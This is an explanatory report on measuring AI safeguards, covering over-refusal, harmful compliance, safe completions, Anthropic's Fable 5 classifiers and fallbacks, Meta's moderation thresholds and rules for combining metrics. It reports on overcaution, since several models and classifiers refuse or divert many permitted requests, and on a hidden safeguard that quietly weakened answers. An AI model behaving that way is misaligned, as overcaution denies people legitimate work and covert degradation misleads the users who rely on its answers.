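The choice of judge matters mostly for measuring harmful compliance. Across models and benchmarks, the two judges' rates had a correlation of 0.990 for over-refusal but only 0.356 for harmful compliance. One judge put Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance on ToxiGen at 0.11% and the other at 1.12%. The judges differed mainly over answers that gave indirect help or began with a warning. One of the researchers checked 50 disagreements and agreed with the first judge in 47 and the second in 41. These counts add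 up to more than 50, perhaps because the check treated refusals and safe answers as the same, so it is hard to say which judge was better.

Automatic judges can also make a system look better than it is. Zbib and colleagues had people check 300 responses that an automatic judge had labelled. On a balanced subset, the models refused 82.0% of harmful prompts and 16.7% of harmless ones according to the judge's labels. The rates were 76.7% and 23.3% according to the human labels, which is worse on both measures.

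All the models in the audit are small or old by the standards of late 2026, and the tests were only in English. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about current products, but a deployer can use the same method on any model it is considering.

### Unequal refusal across groups

An overall error rate can hide differences between groups of people. Safeguards against hate speech, for example, can make a chatbot less useful to the people they are meant to protect. On ToxiGen, Llama-3.1-8B refused 8.61% of harmless prompts overall, but 16.32% of those about Jewish people and 11.52% of those about Latino people. In one case, Llama-3-8B refused to reply to someone who said they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

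Comparing groups by their raw refusal rates can mislead, because some groups appear in more harmful prompts than others. Suppose a model refuses 90% of harmful prompts and 5% of harmless ones, whichever group they mention. If 60% of the prompts about one group are harmful and 40% of those about another, the model will refuse 56% of prompts about the first group and 39% about the second, even though it treats both alike. Al Hasan and Biswas correct for this by calculating separate refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts, then combining them in the same proportions for every group. The correction was up to 1.16 points for Llama-3-8B and 2.16 points for Teuken.

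Their audit also compares how often models comply with hateful prompts about each group. They conclude that models protect disabled people less well than prominent racial and religious groups. The highest compliance rate was 8.99%, for Airavata on prompts about people with mental disabilities. But DeepSeek-R1-7B complied most often with prompts about Jewish people, at 0.59%. These figures don't establish that the pattern holds for all models, but they are a good reason to check every group in each one.

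The way a prompt is written can affect whether a model refuses it more than the prompt's subject does. Zbib and colleagues tested 730 prompts in several forms of Arabic, including Arabizi, an informal style that uses Latin letters. Qwen2.5-3B refused 86.2% of harmful prompts in Modern Standard Arabic but only 22.9% in Arabizi. Llama-3-8B, by contrast, refused too many harmless prompts in Arabizi, 49.6% compared with 16.0% in Modern Standard Arabic. A language model produced the Arabizi versions, and human checkers found 8 of a sample of 30 unnatural or wrong, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the gaps are probably too large for poor conversion to explain. A service whose users write in several languages or scripts needs to measure how often its model answers harmful prompts and refuses harmless ones in each.

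### Moving a threshold and improving a system

In the million-request example, which compares two settings of one system, reducing one type of error increases the other. The audit found almost no relationship between the two types because it compared different systems.

Raising the score needed to block a request can reduce over-refusal but not harmful compliance. A system that better distinguishes harmful from harmless requests can reduce both. Across a varied set of models, differences in strictness create a negative correlation between the two error rates, which can roughly cancel out the positive correlation created by differences in quality.

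*RISA* (Chang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scores each prompt using fixed rules and the model's internal activations. If the score is above a threshold and the model has answered, the system replaces the answer with a refusal. For Llama-3.2-3B, raising the threshold from 0.70 to 0.95 reduced over-refusal from 14% to 11% on XSTest and from 8% to 5% on OR-Bench. It also reduced refusal of harmful prompts from 99% to 96% on one test set and from 93% to 76% on another.

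On the second test set, however, the share of unsafe answers rose only from 0% to 1%, although refusals fell by 17 percentage points. Most of the prompts that the system stopped refusing received answers that the judges considered safe. Measuring recall by refusals can therefore exaggerate how much safety a team loses when it relaxes a threshold.

Requiring slightly higher recall can greatly increase over-refusal. For each of five Arabic-capable models, Zbib and colleagues looked for the trained version with the least over-refusal while refusing at least 90% of harmful prompts. Raising the requirement to 95% increased over-refusal by 7.8 to 23.4 percentage points for four models, and no version of the fifth, Fanar, met it.

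Fanar also shows that better training can reduce both errors. The original model refused 28.8% of harmless prompts and 74.7% of harmful ones. After training on a mixture of helpful answers and refusals, it refused 14.0% and 90.0% respectively. Because such a gain doesn't require trading one error for the other, an organisation should look for similar improvements before deciding how much over-refusal to accept.

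Choosing training examples close to the boundary between harmful and harmless requests can also make the trade-off much less severe. López-Ávila and colleagues wanted a model that would refuse to write political manipulation but still answer factual questions about the same election. They made pairs of harmful and harmless requests on the same subject and added the harmless ones to the training data. On new pairs, over-refusal fell from 32.94% to 4.16%, while refusal of harmful requests fell from 91.88% to 87.72%. If harmful and harmless requests were equally common, the model would answer about seven more harmless requests for each extra harmful one it failed to refuse. They tested only one small model on one subject, but a deployer could write similar pairs for its own policy.

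Adding a safeguard to an existing model does not always improve it. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven add-on defences on six small open models. The strictest, Self-Defend, makes the model examine a request before answering. With Mistral 7B, it cut compliance with unsafe prompts from 28% to 1% but raised full refusals of safe XSTest prompts from 0.4% to 80.8%.

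Another defence filters out text that looks statistically unusual. With this filter, the models refused 43% to 45% of ordinary, safe questions, while Mistral 7B's compliance with unsafe prompts fell only from 28% to 27.5%. Zhang and colleagues still describe such filters as often the safest default for general-purpose assistants, because they are cheap to run and barely affect scores on tests of maths, law and health. That advice puts benchmark accuracy and running costs ahead of over-refusal, but an assistant that refused so many ordinary questions would be of little use even if it scored well on those tests.

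### Partial answers

A system can partly answer a request instead of refusing it, giving general information but leaving out the details that would make the answer dangerous. This is most useful for dual-use requests, which could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose.

OpenAI adopted this approach for GPT-5 in 2025 under the name "safe completions". It had previously trained models to comply or refuse according to the user's apparent intent, which made refusals sensitive to wording (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, 2025). An earlier model, o3, fully answered a technical question about igniting fireworks material but refused a slightly more suspicious request for the same information.

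The newer training teaches the model three kinds of response: a direct answer, a safe completion that stays at a general level, and a refusal that explains itself and suggests alternatives. The model then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each response:

reward = helpfulness × safety

The safety and helpfulness scores both run from 0 to 1. A detailed but clearly dangerous answer has a safety score of 0, so it gets no reward. A flat refusal that is perfectly safe but has a helpfulness score of 0.1 gets a reward of 0.1. A safe partial answer with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, so training favours it over the other two.

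Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as maximising helpfulness within strict safety limits, but multiplying the two scores penalises small breaches without ruling them out, because greater helpfulness can offset the penalty. An answer with a helpfulness of 0.9 and a safety score of 0.8, which indicates a minor breach of policy, receives 0.72. That is more than a fully safe answer with a helpfulness of 0.7 receives.

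The researchers compared models on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 points on malicious ones, and its safe answers were more helpful. Because GPT-5 and o3 differed in many ways besides their safety training, the researchers also trained two models that differed only in that respect, one to refuse and the other to give safe completions. The safe-completion model was more helpful and was safer on dual-use prompts, but it was slightly less safe on malicious requests for help with wrongdoing. Human reviewers who had not seen OpenAI's policy rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal model. They found its answers more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

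Users tend to prefer partial answers to refusals. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 480 people to rate responses to requests that had been assigned a harmless or malicious motive. Partial answers more than halved negative reactions compared with flat refusals. But participants liked full answers best even when the motive was malicious, so a company that tuned its safeguards to user satisfaction would reward harmful compliance.

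The partial answers in that experiment were deliberately vague, with no notice that anything was missing. Users may find such answers pleasant to read but mistake them for complete ones. Partial answers can be more open. In OpenAI's published example, GPT-5 says what it will not provide before offering safer help. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a method that makes refusals more informative and constructive without changing the decision to refuse.

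Partial answers are harder to measure because precision and recall assume that the system either blocks a request or does not. Zbib and colleagues examined 44 responses that did not count as effective refusals of harmful prompts. A simple count of refusals would record all 44 as the same failure, but 25 gave harmful help, 9 mixed a refusal with some of the requested content, 6 were confused or irrelevant and 4 steered the user towards something safe.

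The severity of unsafe answers also matters, and counting them does not measure it. On prompts about dangerous biology, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's.

Average helpfulness scores can also mislead, because OpenAI's graders scored helpfulness only when an answer was safe. Suppose two models each receive 50 easy requests and 50 hard ones, and both get the top score of 4 on the easy ones. On the hard requests, one model gives safe partial answers that score 2, and the other gives dangerous answers that are excluded from the average. The first model averages 3 and the second averages 4, even though the first handled every hard request better. This effect may have understated GPT-5's advantage over o3 in OpenAI's comparison, since GPT-5 gave fewer unsafe answers.

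The definition of "unsafe" can also change along with the training. Under OpenAI's old policy on wrongdoing, the model was supposed to refuse any request that came too close to seeking instructions. Under the new policy, an answer is unsafe if it meaningfully helps someone cause harm, so a general overview of how car thieves work is acceptable. An organisation that makes such a change needs to grade its old and new systems by the same rules. Otherwise, the new system may appear safer just because the definition is looser.

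The benefits office faces a similar choice when a claimant asks its chatbot how the office detects undeclared work. Refusing to answer wouldn't help someone who wants to know what to report, but describing the checks in full could help someone evade them. The chatbot could explain which earnings claimants must declare and say that it can't describe the checks in detail. To evaluate that reply, the office would need to grade how much it helped the claimant, how much it could help someone commit fraud, and whether it made clear that it had left something out.

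## How companies set and move the blocking threshold

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safety classifiers that it had deliberately set to block many harmless requests. Fable 5 runs on the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, and Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5's classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means collecting a model's answers to train a rival model. A flagged request triggered what Anthropic calls a fallback, in which a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered the request and the user saw a notice.

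Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a cybersecurity classifier that blocks clearly harmful requests and ambiguous ones, such as a request to find vulnerabilities, which could come from an attacker or a defender. The threshold is set to also block a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless but have a small chance of being harmful. This makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through because the classifier slightly misjudged it. It also means that a user who finds a small gap in the classifier will usually reach only low-risk material. Anthropic made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

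Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, mainly because waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed the release by weeks or months, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic, while a legitimate user would be frustrated but would still get an answer from the weaker model. This follows the cost rule in the first section, although Anthropic did not quantify either harm.

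### Who bore the false alarms

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. Varin Khera, a security executive, described this to SecurityWeek as a false positive rate of roughly 5%, but a false positive rate covers only harmless requests. Anthropic's figure counts sessions, which can contain many requests, and includes sessions where the block was justified.

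The average also doesn't show how unevenly the blocks fell. A biologist using Fable 5 would have seen them constantly, while someone writing marketing copy might never have seen one. *The Batch*, an AI newsletter, collected independent testers' results in *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Artificial Analysis, a testing company, saw fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI measured 93.18% accuracy when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

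Specialists complained within days. Valentina Palmiotti, a security researcher at IBM, said in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable* (2026) that the model rejected anything even loosely related to cybersecurity, including a request to read a blog post. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz wrote that it flagged the word "cancer", according to *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*. Matt Suiche, also a security specialist, said a request for secure code triggered a downgrade, although writing secure code is ordinary good practice. AIChief reports that he also found the strictness understandable so early on.

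In *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions*, Adiniaev, Omar and colleagues (2026) tested the kind of health questions the public asks. They found that fallback depended on disease words and the framing of the question, not on unsafe intent. "Survive", "cancer" and "cured" were among the words most closely associated with it. Another company's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered 218 of the 243 questions that had triggered a fallback. Anthropic had chosen to block most of biology, so these results do not show that the classifier was malfunctioning, but they do show that the choice hindered patients and their families as well as professional biologists. Adiniaev and colleagues recommend that audits of medical AI report fallback rates alongside the quality of answers.

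### The hidden safeguard

Fable 5 also had a safeguard that weakened its answers, without notifying users, when they asked for help developing advanced language models, such as building the systems that train them. Anthropic disclosed the safeguard in the 319-page system card, the safety document it publishes with a model, and estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) describes the backlash. Nathan Lambert, who researches open models, objected to losing access for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use the model for its own research while weakening it for others.

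Anthropic reversed the policy the day after the launch and made the safeguard a visible fallback. In an explanation reproduced on the programmer Simon Willison's blog (2026), the company said that users can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be robust, which takes time. A hidden one can be narrower, so the company could release it quickly "with very few false positives". Anthropic now called the choice of a hidden safeguard "the wrong tradeoff", and a spokesperson told Goldman that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers.

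The hidden version may well have had better error rates. But a researcher who unknowingly receives a weakened answer may build on bad advice, and cannot switch models or report the mistake. False positive rates do not measure this harm, and it is a good reason to require visibility even if that means a few more false alarms.

### A stricter classifier in July

On 12 June the US government imposed export controls on both models after Amazon researchers reported a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone, then restored Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. It warned that the classifier would also flag a larger number of harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, but did not say how many more.

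By Anthropic's own account, the extra false alarms added little direct protection. It had found that several weaker models could do the same work, and it placed the behaviour inside the safety margin. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, also described the prompts as defensive. Accepting the false alarms did get Anthropic permission to sell the model again after 19 days. A developer that sets a threshold may therefore count the loss of its product among the consequences of a miss, and that loss can far exceed the harm from the missed request itself.

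Security experts told Axios that companies that fear punishment may remove abilities that defenders rely on. But a government has reason not to let the company that profits from a model decide alone which failures are minor. Anthropic says government researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### The August rewrite

Anthropic's next change instead made its biology classifier block less. The classifier works from written rules about what to block, and the company rewrote these to describe harmless uses in detail. It consulted experts inside and outside the company, produced new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. On 7 August it announced that biology-related fallbacks had dropped by about 85% in its tests. Fable 5 could now answer far more questions about symptoms, lab results and school biology. Requests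 in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5.

The announcement does not give the share of harmful requests that the old and new classifiers missed. Anthropic says it verified that the new one would still "generally" trigger on harmful and dual-use research content, which could mean 99% of the time or 90%. The fall in fallbacks doesn't show how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. Suppose the old classifier diverted 1,000 biology requests, 20 of them harmful. After an 85% fall, the new one would divert 150, which could include all 20 harmful requests or only 10.

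Anthropic's diagram shows the boundary moving so that more requests pass, and the company says the classifier also became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones. Outsiders could separate the two effects if Anthropic ran the old and new classifiers on the same harmful requests and published both recall rates.

| Date in 2026 | Change | Figure announced | Figure missing from the announcement |
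|---|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Launch with a wide safety margin | Fallback in under 5% of sessions | Share of fallbacks that were mistakes |
| 1 July | Stricter cybersecurity classifier | Reported technique blocked in over 99% of cases | Increase in harmless requests flagged |
| 7 August | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Share of harmful requests missed |

Each announcement gives a figure for the error that the company was trying to reduce or contain, but not for the other error. Anthropic evidently has some of the missing figures. Its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that customers pay for certain requests that the biology, distillation and model-development classifiers block, because Anthropic wants to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards. The page adds that Anthropic's false positive rates were lowest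 in those categories as of September 2026, but it does not give the rates.

### Sonnet 5 and later models

Anthropic publishes how often its models, when run without the separate classifiers, help with malicious requests and how often they refuse permitted ones. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, a cheaper model, describes a test with 61 malicious coding requests, such as help with malware, and 61 sensitive but permitted ones, such as testing a website for vulnerabilities. The test ran each request ten times.

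| Model | Malicious requests refused | Permitted requests helped |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.60% | 97.33% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.37% | 91.55% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 96.21% | 89.16% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.25% | 99.64% |

Sonnet 5 refused far more malicious requests than its predecessor, but it also refused more permitted ones, with its over-refusal rate rising from 2.67% to 8.45%. On a test with equal numbers of each kind, it refused 2.7 more malicious requests for each additional permitted one. But if only 1% of real requests of this kind were malicious, it would refuse about 36 more permitted requests for each additional malicious one. The permitted requests in the test are sensitive by design, so the increase would affect ordinary coding less. The test is also small, and the rise in over-refusal comes from about three or four of the 61 permitted prompts.

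The same table suggests the trade-off was avoidable, because Mythos 5 refused nearly as many malicious requests as Sonnet 5 and helped with almost every permitted one. Smaller models can also improve on both measures. Anthropic (2026) reports in its Transparency Hub, a public summary of its model tests, that Claude Haiku 5.5 refused 84.3% of malicious requests, up from 66.6% for Haiku 4.5, and helped with 98.9% of permitted ones, up from 88.7%.

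The Hub's entry on Haiku 5.5 lists a refusal rate of 85.2% for Sonnet 5.5, which came out in September. This is lower than Sonnet 5's rate, but it is unclear whether Anthropic relaxed the model on purpose, because the company updates the test between releases and the entry omits Sonnet 5.5's figure for permitted requests. None of these results covers the classifiers that produce Fable 5's fallbacks, so they do not supply the information missing from the August announcement.

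### Meta's move in the other direction

In January 2025 Meta decided to accept more missed violations in return for fewer wrongful removals. Its automated systems and human reviewers moderate what people post on Facebook and Instagram rather than model output, but the same two errors occur. A wrongly removed post is a false positive, and a harmful post that stays up is a miss.

SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Meta would require its systems to have "a much higher degree of confidence" before removing a post. Meta would focus automated detection on severe violations and wait for a user to report lesser ones. Meta explained that it was making too many mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been wrong.

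Enforcement mistakes then fell by more than 75% in the US, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025), and by more than 90% worldwide by the third quarter, according to Particle.news' *Meta Reports 90%+ Drop in Enforcement Mistakes*. But as Social Media Today pointed out, a company that removes fewer posts will make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement does not improve.

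Precision, the share of removals that were correct, is a better test of judgement, and Meta began to publish it in December 2025. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) puts it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. If one or two removals in ten were wrong before the change and about one in ten afterwards, better judgement could at most have roughly halved the number of mistakes. The rest of a 90% fall in mistakes would have to come from making fewer removals, assuming that the figures cover the same kinds of removal. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram by the end of June 2026.

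Meta reports the prevalence of harmful content, which is an estimate of how often rule-breaking material appears on its platforms. Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories, but rose in some and fell in others.

| Violent and graphic content | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Instagram | Not given | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |

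In *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), Meta attributes the fall on Facebook in late 2025 to adjustments in its detection technology, and the later rise to world events. It describes the rise as 0.05%, but in relative terms the increase is about a third on Facebook and a half on Instagram. Over the same months, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, after Meta used language models to find posts that its other systems had missed.

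These figures show no sign of a general surge in harmful content, but they are weak evidence of how much the higher threshold let through. Prevalence depends on how much harmful material people post as well as on the share Meta misses. Meta attributed several increases in 2025 to changes in how it trains reviewers, which affected the labels used to estimate prevalence. It had also rewritten its hate speech rules to permit some posts it used to remove (Engadget, *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*), so those posts no longer count as misses. The precision figures have a similar limit, because Meta's own reviewers judge a sample of removals against Meta's own rules (Meta, *Precision*, 2025). Even so, Meta gives its users a figure for each side of the trade-off, which Anthropic did not do in its announcements about Fable 5.

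### Alternatives to moving the threshold

Moving a threshold takes little time, but it exchanges one kind of error for the other. A better classifier avoids that exchange but takes research. Anthropic's biology rewrite arrived almost two months after the launch.

Companies can improve a classifier by checking requests in two stages, as Anthropic does for Opus 5. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* describes a first check that uses little compute. It reads the model's internal activations on every request and passes anything suspicious to a second model, which judges the request and the answer. As an invented example, suppose the first stage flags 99% of harmful requests and 5% of harmless ones, and the second confirms 98% of the harmful requests it receives but clears 90% of the harmless ones. Together they would catch 97% of harmful requests and block only 0.5% of harmless ones. Cybersecurity fallbacks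 are less frequent on Opus 5 than on Fable 5, although this may partly reflect a looser setting for a less dangerous model.

A fallback to a weaker model leaves the number of false alarms unchanged but makes each one less harmful to the user than a refusal. Under the cost rule, this justifies blocking more requests. If a missed harmful request is 1,000 times as bad as a flat refusal, a company should block any request with more than about a 0.1% chance of being harmful. If a fallback is only a fifth as bad for the user as a refusal, the threshold drops to about 0.02%. Fallbacks therefore work well with a wide safety margin, provided that the weaker model is good enough for most users and much less useful to attackers. They are little help to a drug designer who needs the stronger model.

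Companies can set different thresholds for different users by verifying who they are. Suppose one in 1,000 virology questions from the public has a harmful purpose, compared with one in 100,000 from laboratories that the company has checked. For each legitimate question blocked, blocking the laboratories' questions would then prevent about a hundredth as much harm as blocking the public's. Anthropic applies this idea in its Life Sciences Verification Program, which gives professionals in the field more permissive biology safeguards. Its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for defensive security work on its Opus models.

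Verification requires somebody to check the users, and people without an established employer will probably find it hardest to qualify. A company also has to set up the checks before it needs them. The June export controls barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone. One commentator in SecurityWeek objected that restricted access leaves ordinary commercial security teams to face automated attacks without the strongest tools.

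An organisation that builds on Fable 5 cannot move Anthropic's threshold, but it can decide what happens after a block. Organisations that use Anthropic's API receive a refusal by default and have to set up the fallback themselves. The classifiers also check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a leaflet that the user never saw could trigger a block in a health charity's chatbot. The charity would need to run its own typical questions through the complete system, count fallbacks and refusals separately, and repeat the test whenever Anthropic changes a classifier.

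## Turning several metrics into one decision

Moving a threshold trades one type of error for another within a single system. An organisation choosing between systems has more metrics to weigh and needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Guides to metrics often don't provide one. For example, *From Performance to Purpose* (Levinson and Feldman, 2026) sorts the considerations in choosing a language model into performance, interaction, operations and governance, but proposes no way to combine the results.

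Suppose the benefits office has three versions of its assistant, which answers claimants' questions and flags claims for checking. The office measures each version's accuracy in answering questions, the impact ratio of its flags between two groups, and the share of its answers that are harmful. The figures are invented.

| System | Accuracy | Impact ratio | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 0.78 | 0.6% |
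| B | 89% | 0.86 | 0.4% |
| C | 85% | 0.95 | 0.1% |

### Four rules and three winners

The least controversial rule is to discard any system that another one dominates, meaning that the other is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. The remaining systems form the Pareto frontier. Here all three remain, because each gain in accuracy comes with a worse impact ratio and more harmful answers. The rule doesn't require a judgement about which metric matters more, so it seldom leaves only one system.

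A weighted sum combines the metrics into a single score for each system. The office rescales each metric so that the worst system scores 0 and the best scores 1, multiplies each result by a weight, and adds them up. With weights of 0.6 for accuracy and 0.2 for each of the other metrics, system A scores highest.

| System | Accuracy (rescaled) | Impact ratio (rescaled) | Harmful answers (rescaled) | Weighted sum |
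|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| C | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The textbook chapter *Chapter 8 Multi-Criteria Decision-Making* (2025) calls such a method compensatory because a high score on one criterion can make up for a low score on another. This is how A wins despite coming last on two of the three metrics.

The office could instead set floors, which are minimum standards that a system must meet before its other metrics count. Suppose it requires an impact ratio of at least 0.80 and allows at most 0.5% harmful answers. A fails both tests, while B and C pass. The office would then choose B because it is more accurate than C.

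Under strict priority, the office compares systems on its most important metric and uses the next one only to break a tie. With safety first, C wins. C would also beat a system with 99% accuracy and 0.11% harmful answers, a result few people would want. Exact ties are rare, so the lower-ranked metrics hardly ever affect the choice.

Treating small differences as ties can make choices inconsistent. Suppose an organisation is comparing three models, treats gaps of up to 0.3 percentage points in harmful answers as ties, and breaks ties by accuracy. Model A can beat B, and B can beat C, because each pair is tied on harmful answers and the winner is more accurate. But C beats A if its rate of harmful answers is 0.5 points lower.

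The weighted sum almost never picks B. If the office splits the remaining weight equally between the other two metrics, A wins whenever accuracy's weight is above 50.4%, and C wins whenever it is below 49.7%. B wins only between those values. If the office counted only accuracy and harmful answers, no weights would make B win. A weighted sum can pass over a balanced option in this way when it lies between two more extreme ones. Officials who think B is the sensible compromise may therefore struggle to find weights that select it.

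### How a useless system changes the winner

Suppose a supplier offers a fourth system, D, with 60% accuracy, an impact ratio of 0.78 and 0.6% harmful answers. Nobody would choose it, since B and C beat it on all three metrics and A is far more accurate and otherwise equal. But if the office adds D to the spreadsheet and keeps the same weights, C ranks first.

| System | Weighted sum without D | Weighted sum with D |
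|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.87 |
| D | – | 0.00 |

The rescaling causes this. Without D, accuracy runs from 85% to 92%, so C's 85% becomes 0. With D, it runs from 60% to 92%, so C's 85% becomes 0.78. The other two scales stay the same because D only ties with A for the worst result on each.

Without D, seven points of accuracy were worth 0.6, so one more correct answer in 1,000 was worth about 0.0086, while one fewer harmful answer was worth 0.04. The weights therefore made avoiding a harmful answer about 4.7 times as important as giving a correct one. With D in the list, the same weights make it 21 times as important, even though nobody at the office changed their mind about safety. The effect of a weight of 0.2 depends on the range it applies to.

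Decision researchers call this rank reversal. *On Intensity of Preference Rank Reversal in the AHP* (2025) traces its systematic study to Belton and Gear, who found that in a widely used scoring method, adding a dominated or nearly identical option could reorder the original options. Edalatpanah (2026), in *PEJWAK*, reproduced the effect using a more elaborate score and invented data on eight suppliers. Adding a ninth supplier that was worse than all the others on all five criteria reversed the order of three pairs.

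Discarding dominated systems first would have removed D, but it doesn't solve the general problem. A fifth system with 60% accuracy, an impact ratio of 0.96 and 0.1% harmful answers would stay on the frontier because it has the best impact ratio. It would stretch the accuracy scale just as D did, and C would win again.

The reliable remedy is to fix the lowest and highest values of each scale in advance. Each system's score then depends only on its own results, as Edalatpanah proves for the supplier score, so adding or removing other systems cannot reorder the rest. The office still has to choose these values carefully, because they determine how much a point of accuracy adds to the score. It may be simpler to drop the rescaling and state how many correct answers offset one harmful answer.

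#### Combining rankings instead of scores

A team can avoid scales altogether by ranking the systems on each metric and combining the rankings, but this has a similar problem, because adding one system can reverse the order of two others. In *Beyond Arrow*, Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026) studied published results for 23 language models on exam questions in 57 subjects. For world history, they averaged each model's ranks for accuracy, speed and length of answer. Claude-3-Opus came third and GPT-3.5 fifth. When they added Llama-2, which was less accurate than any model in the list but faster than Claude-3-Opus, GPT-3.5 moved ahead of Claude-3-Opus. They found reversals of this kind in 44 of the 57 subjects.

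Comparing models two at a time and choosing the one that does better on most metrics removes the influence of third models, but it can produce a cycle. On formal logic, GPT-4 beat Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beat GPT-3.5 on accuracy and speed, and GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 on speed and length. Gordienko and colleagues found at least one such cycle in 51 subjects. The models are old, but the problem comes from combining rankings this way and could arise with any models.

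It has a general explanation. In 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can meet all of these conditions:

- It gives a coherent overall ranking for any set of individual rankings.
- If every metric prefers one option to another, so does the overall ranking.
- The order of two options depends only on how each metric orders those two.
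- No single metric always gets its way.

Strict priority meets the first three conditions but fails the last. The theorem does not apply to a weighted sum with fixed scales, because the sum uses the size of each difference as well as the order.

The theorem allows for every possible pattern of rankings, but real metrics often produce more orderly ones. Pairwise voting gives a coherent result if a team can line up its models so that each metric ranks one model highest and the others lower the further they are from it in either direction. Gordienko and colleagues found this pattern in every subject for 1,426 of the 3,486 combinations of models and metrics they tried. Systems A, B and C also fit the pattern. Voting would pick C by two metrics to one, but it would still pick C if C were only 20% accurate.

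### Guardrails in A/B tests

Product teams more often have to decide whether to release a change to an existing product. Many choose a success metric that the change should improve, and several guardrail metrics that act as a kind of floor, because the change must not worsen them beyond a set margin.

Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, set out the rule that the music service Spotify uses. It recommends releasing a change only if:

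- at least one success metric is significantly better
- every guardrail metric is demonstrably no worse than its margin allows
- no metric is significantly worse
- checks on the experiment itself, such as whether users were split as planned, find no fault.

In one example, a team wants people to play more music. It uses minutes of podcasts played as a guardrail metric, so that music listening does not grow merely by taking listeners from podcasts.

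The second and third conditions differ in what the data must show. In a test for deterioration, a change is presumed harmless until the data show otherwise. In a non-inferiority test, which Spotify uses for guardrails, the change is presumed too harmful until the data show that any worsening is smaller than the margin. The two tests usually agree when there is plenty of data, but when there is little, a harmful change will often pass the test for deterioration and almost never pass the non-inferiority test.

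Suppose the office runs system B and tries out system A, which raises the rate of harmful answers from 0.4% to 0.6%. In 1,000 answers from each, about four of B's and six of A's would be harmful. A standard test for deterioration would detect this increase only about 16% of the time, by a rough calculation. The team would therefore probably report "no significant change in safety", even though A gives 50% more harmful answers.

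Demanding proof, however, requires large samples. Even if the new version were exactly as safe as the old one, the office would need nearly 50,000 answers from each to have an 80% chance of showing that the new version raises the rate by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Rarer harms are even harder to detect. If a new version gives dangerous advice once in 2,000 conversations, a trial of 1,000 conversations has about a 61% chance of containing no example. Over a million conversations, the same version would give such advice about 500 times. The office would need roughly 6,000 conversations without a case to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 2,000. For harms this rare, testing the system with difficult questions is usually more informative than waiting for users to ask them. A new version can also do well in an A/B test while causing a harm that no metric covers, as with the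 chatbot release described in the next section.

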